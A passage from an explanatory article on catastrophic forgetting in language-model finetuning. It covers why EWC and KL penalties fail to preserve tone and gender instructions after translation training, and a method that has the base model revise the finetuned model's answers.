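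### Why related abilities may be less safe

EWC still failed when Scholz and colleagues estimated the importance of weights from the control examples instead of general data. The score on translation instructions stayed low, at 34.8, and the general average fell to 58.1. They tried this because estimates from general data might have missed the weights that handle formality and gender. The two sets of estimates had almost the same pattern across the model's layers, though they could still differ for individual weights.

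The researchers suggest that the training gradient explains the difference. Solving a mathematics problem and translating a sentence may depend on fairly different weights, so translation training changes the weights used for mathematics only slightly. But formality control operates on the same inputs as translation, so each of the million training examples can change the weights that control formality.

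A simplified calculation shows why EWC would struggle with this. If training pushes a weight with a constant force g, the spring stops it at a distance of

$$\theta-\theta^{*}=\frac{g}{\lambda F}$$

Suppose two weights are equally important, so both have springs of stiffness λF = 10. If translation training pushes one with a force of 0.1 and the other with a force of 1, the first moves 0.01 from its original value and the second moves 0.1, ten times as far. A stiffer spring would keep the second weight closer to its original value, but it might also stop the model from learning to translate better.

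This is still a hypothesis, because the researchers didn't measure how far individual weights moved. But it fits the original EWC experiments, where Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that two very similar tasks used mostly the same weights throughout the network, while two dissimilar tasks used more separate weights in the early layers.

If the hypothesis is right, being related to the trained task can help an ability or harm it. Ordinary German→English translation uses much of what Amharic→English training teaches and requires the same kind of output, so the changes to the shared weights help it. A request for formal Spanish also resembles the training examples, but meeting it requires something the training never rewarded. The million training prompts contained no instruction except to translate, so the model could learn to ignore the rest of a prompt without doing worse in training.

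In the Spanish experiment, the model could still translate German but became much worse at following instructions about tone and gender in it. The training data contained no German. Average translation quality between English and German hardly changed, going from 87.6 to 87.4 COMET. But when the prompt asked for a particular tone in German, the score fell from 94.0 to 58.8, and when it asked for a particular gender, the score fell from 57.0 to 9.2.

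Gu and colleagues similarly attribute poor translation between unseen language pairs to inputs that closely resemble the training data but require a different output. Finetuning probably does the least harm to abilities that require the same behaviour as the trained task, and the most to those that share only its inputs.

The same reasoning may explain why the KL penalty achieved so little. It limited how much the model changed on translation inputs, where the model had to change to improve, and didn't directly limit changes in its answers to other prompts. Divergence on the new task predicted forgetting quite well in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, but penalising it in Scholz and colleagues' experiment raised the general average by only 2.0 points over standard finetuning. Calculating the penalty on general prompts and on translation prompts with extra instructions would be a better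 test, but Scholz and colleagues didn't try it. They also didn't test on-policy training, which might better preserve the model's ability to follow those extra instructions.

### Keeping the base model in use

All of these remedies try to fit the old and new abilities into one set of weights. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) uses two models instead. The finetuned model first answers the user's question. The base model then receives the question and that answer, with an instruction to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors, and writes the final reply. The method needs no further training, so it also works with finetuned models that others have already published.

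The researchers tested 19 pairs of models, of which 8 finetuned models specialised in mathematics, 8 in programming and 3 in estimating the nutritional content of meals. These are some of the average scores:

| Test | Base model | Finetuned model | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| Instruction following, mathematics models | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| Programming | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
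| Questions in a conversation, programming models | 95.9 | 62.2 | 93.1 |
| Error on meals described in other languages (lower is better) | 85.6 | 59.6 | 63.6 |
| Replies in the user's language, same meals | 77.3 | 1.9 | 73.7 |

The last two rows come closest to the problem with translation instructions, because one answer has to combine the new skill with an old one. The nutrition models were trained only on English and almost always replied in the wrong language, while the base models replied in the right language but estimated badly. Combined, they did each task nearly as well as the model that was better at it.

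Combining the two models was necessary for these gains, because a second attempt at the question did not produce them. When Tang and colleagues gave each model its own first answer instead, the base models remained poor at nutrition, and the finetuned models still replied in the user's language only 1.3% of the time.

The method doesn't repair the finetuned model, and every question requires two answers, one after the other. With LoRA, the extra memory needed should be small, since one copy of the base model can produce both answers, first with the adapter switched on and then with it off. Like ProMoT's removable prompt, this keeps the original behaviour available. Smaller base models were less reliable. On mathematics problems with formatting rules, the 7-billion-parameter base model often returned only the final answer and broke the rules. The combined score for instruction following was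 7.5 points below the base model's with the 7-billion-parameter models and 1.8 points below with the 32-billion-parameter models.

Tang and colleagues didn't test translation. An instruction-tuned Llama could probably rewrite a good but informal Spanish translation in a formal style, since it could follow that instruction before finetuning. A translation into a language the base model barely knows would be harder to edit, because the model might introduce errors or miss existing ones.
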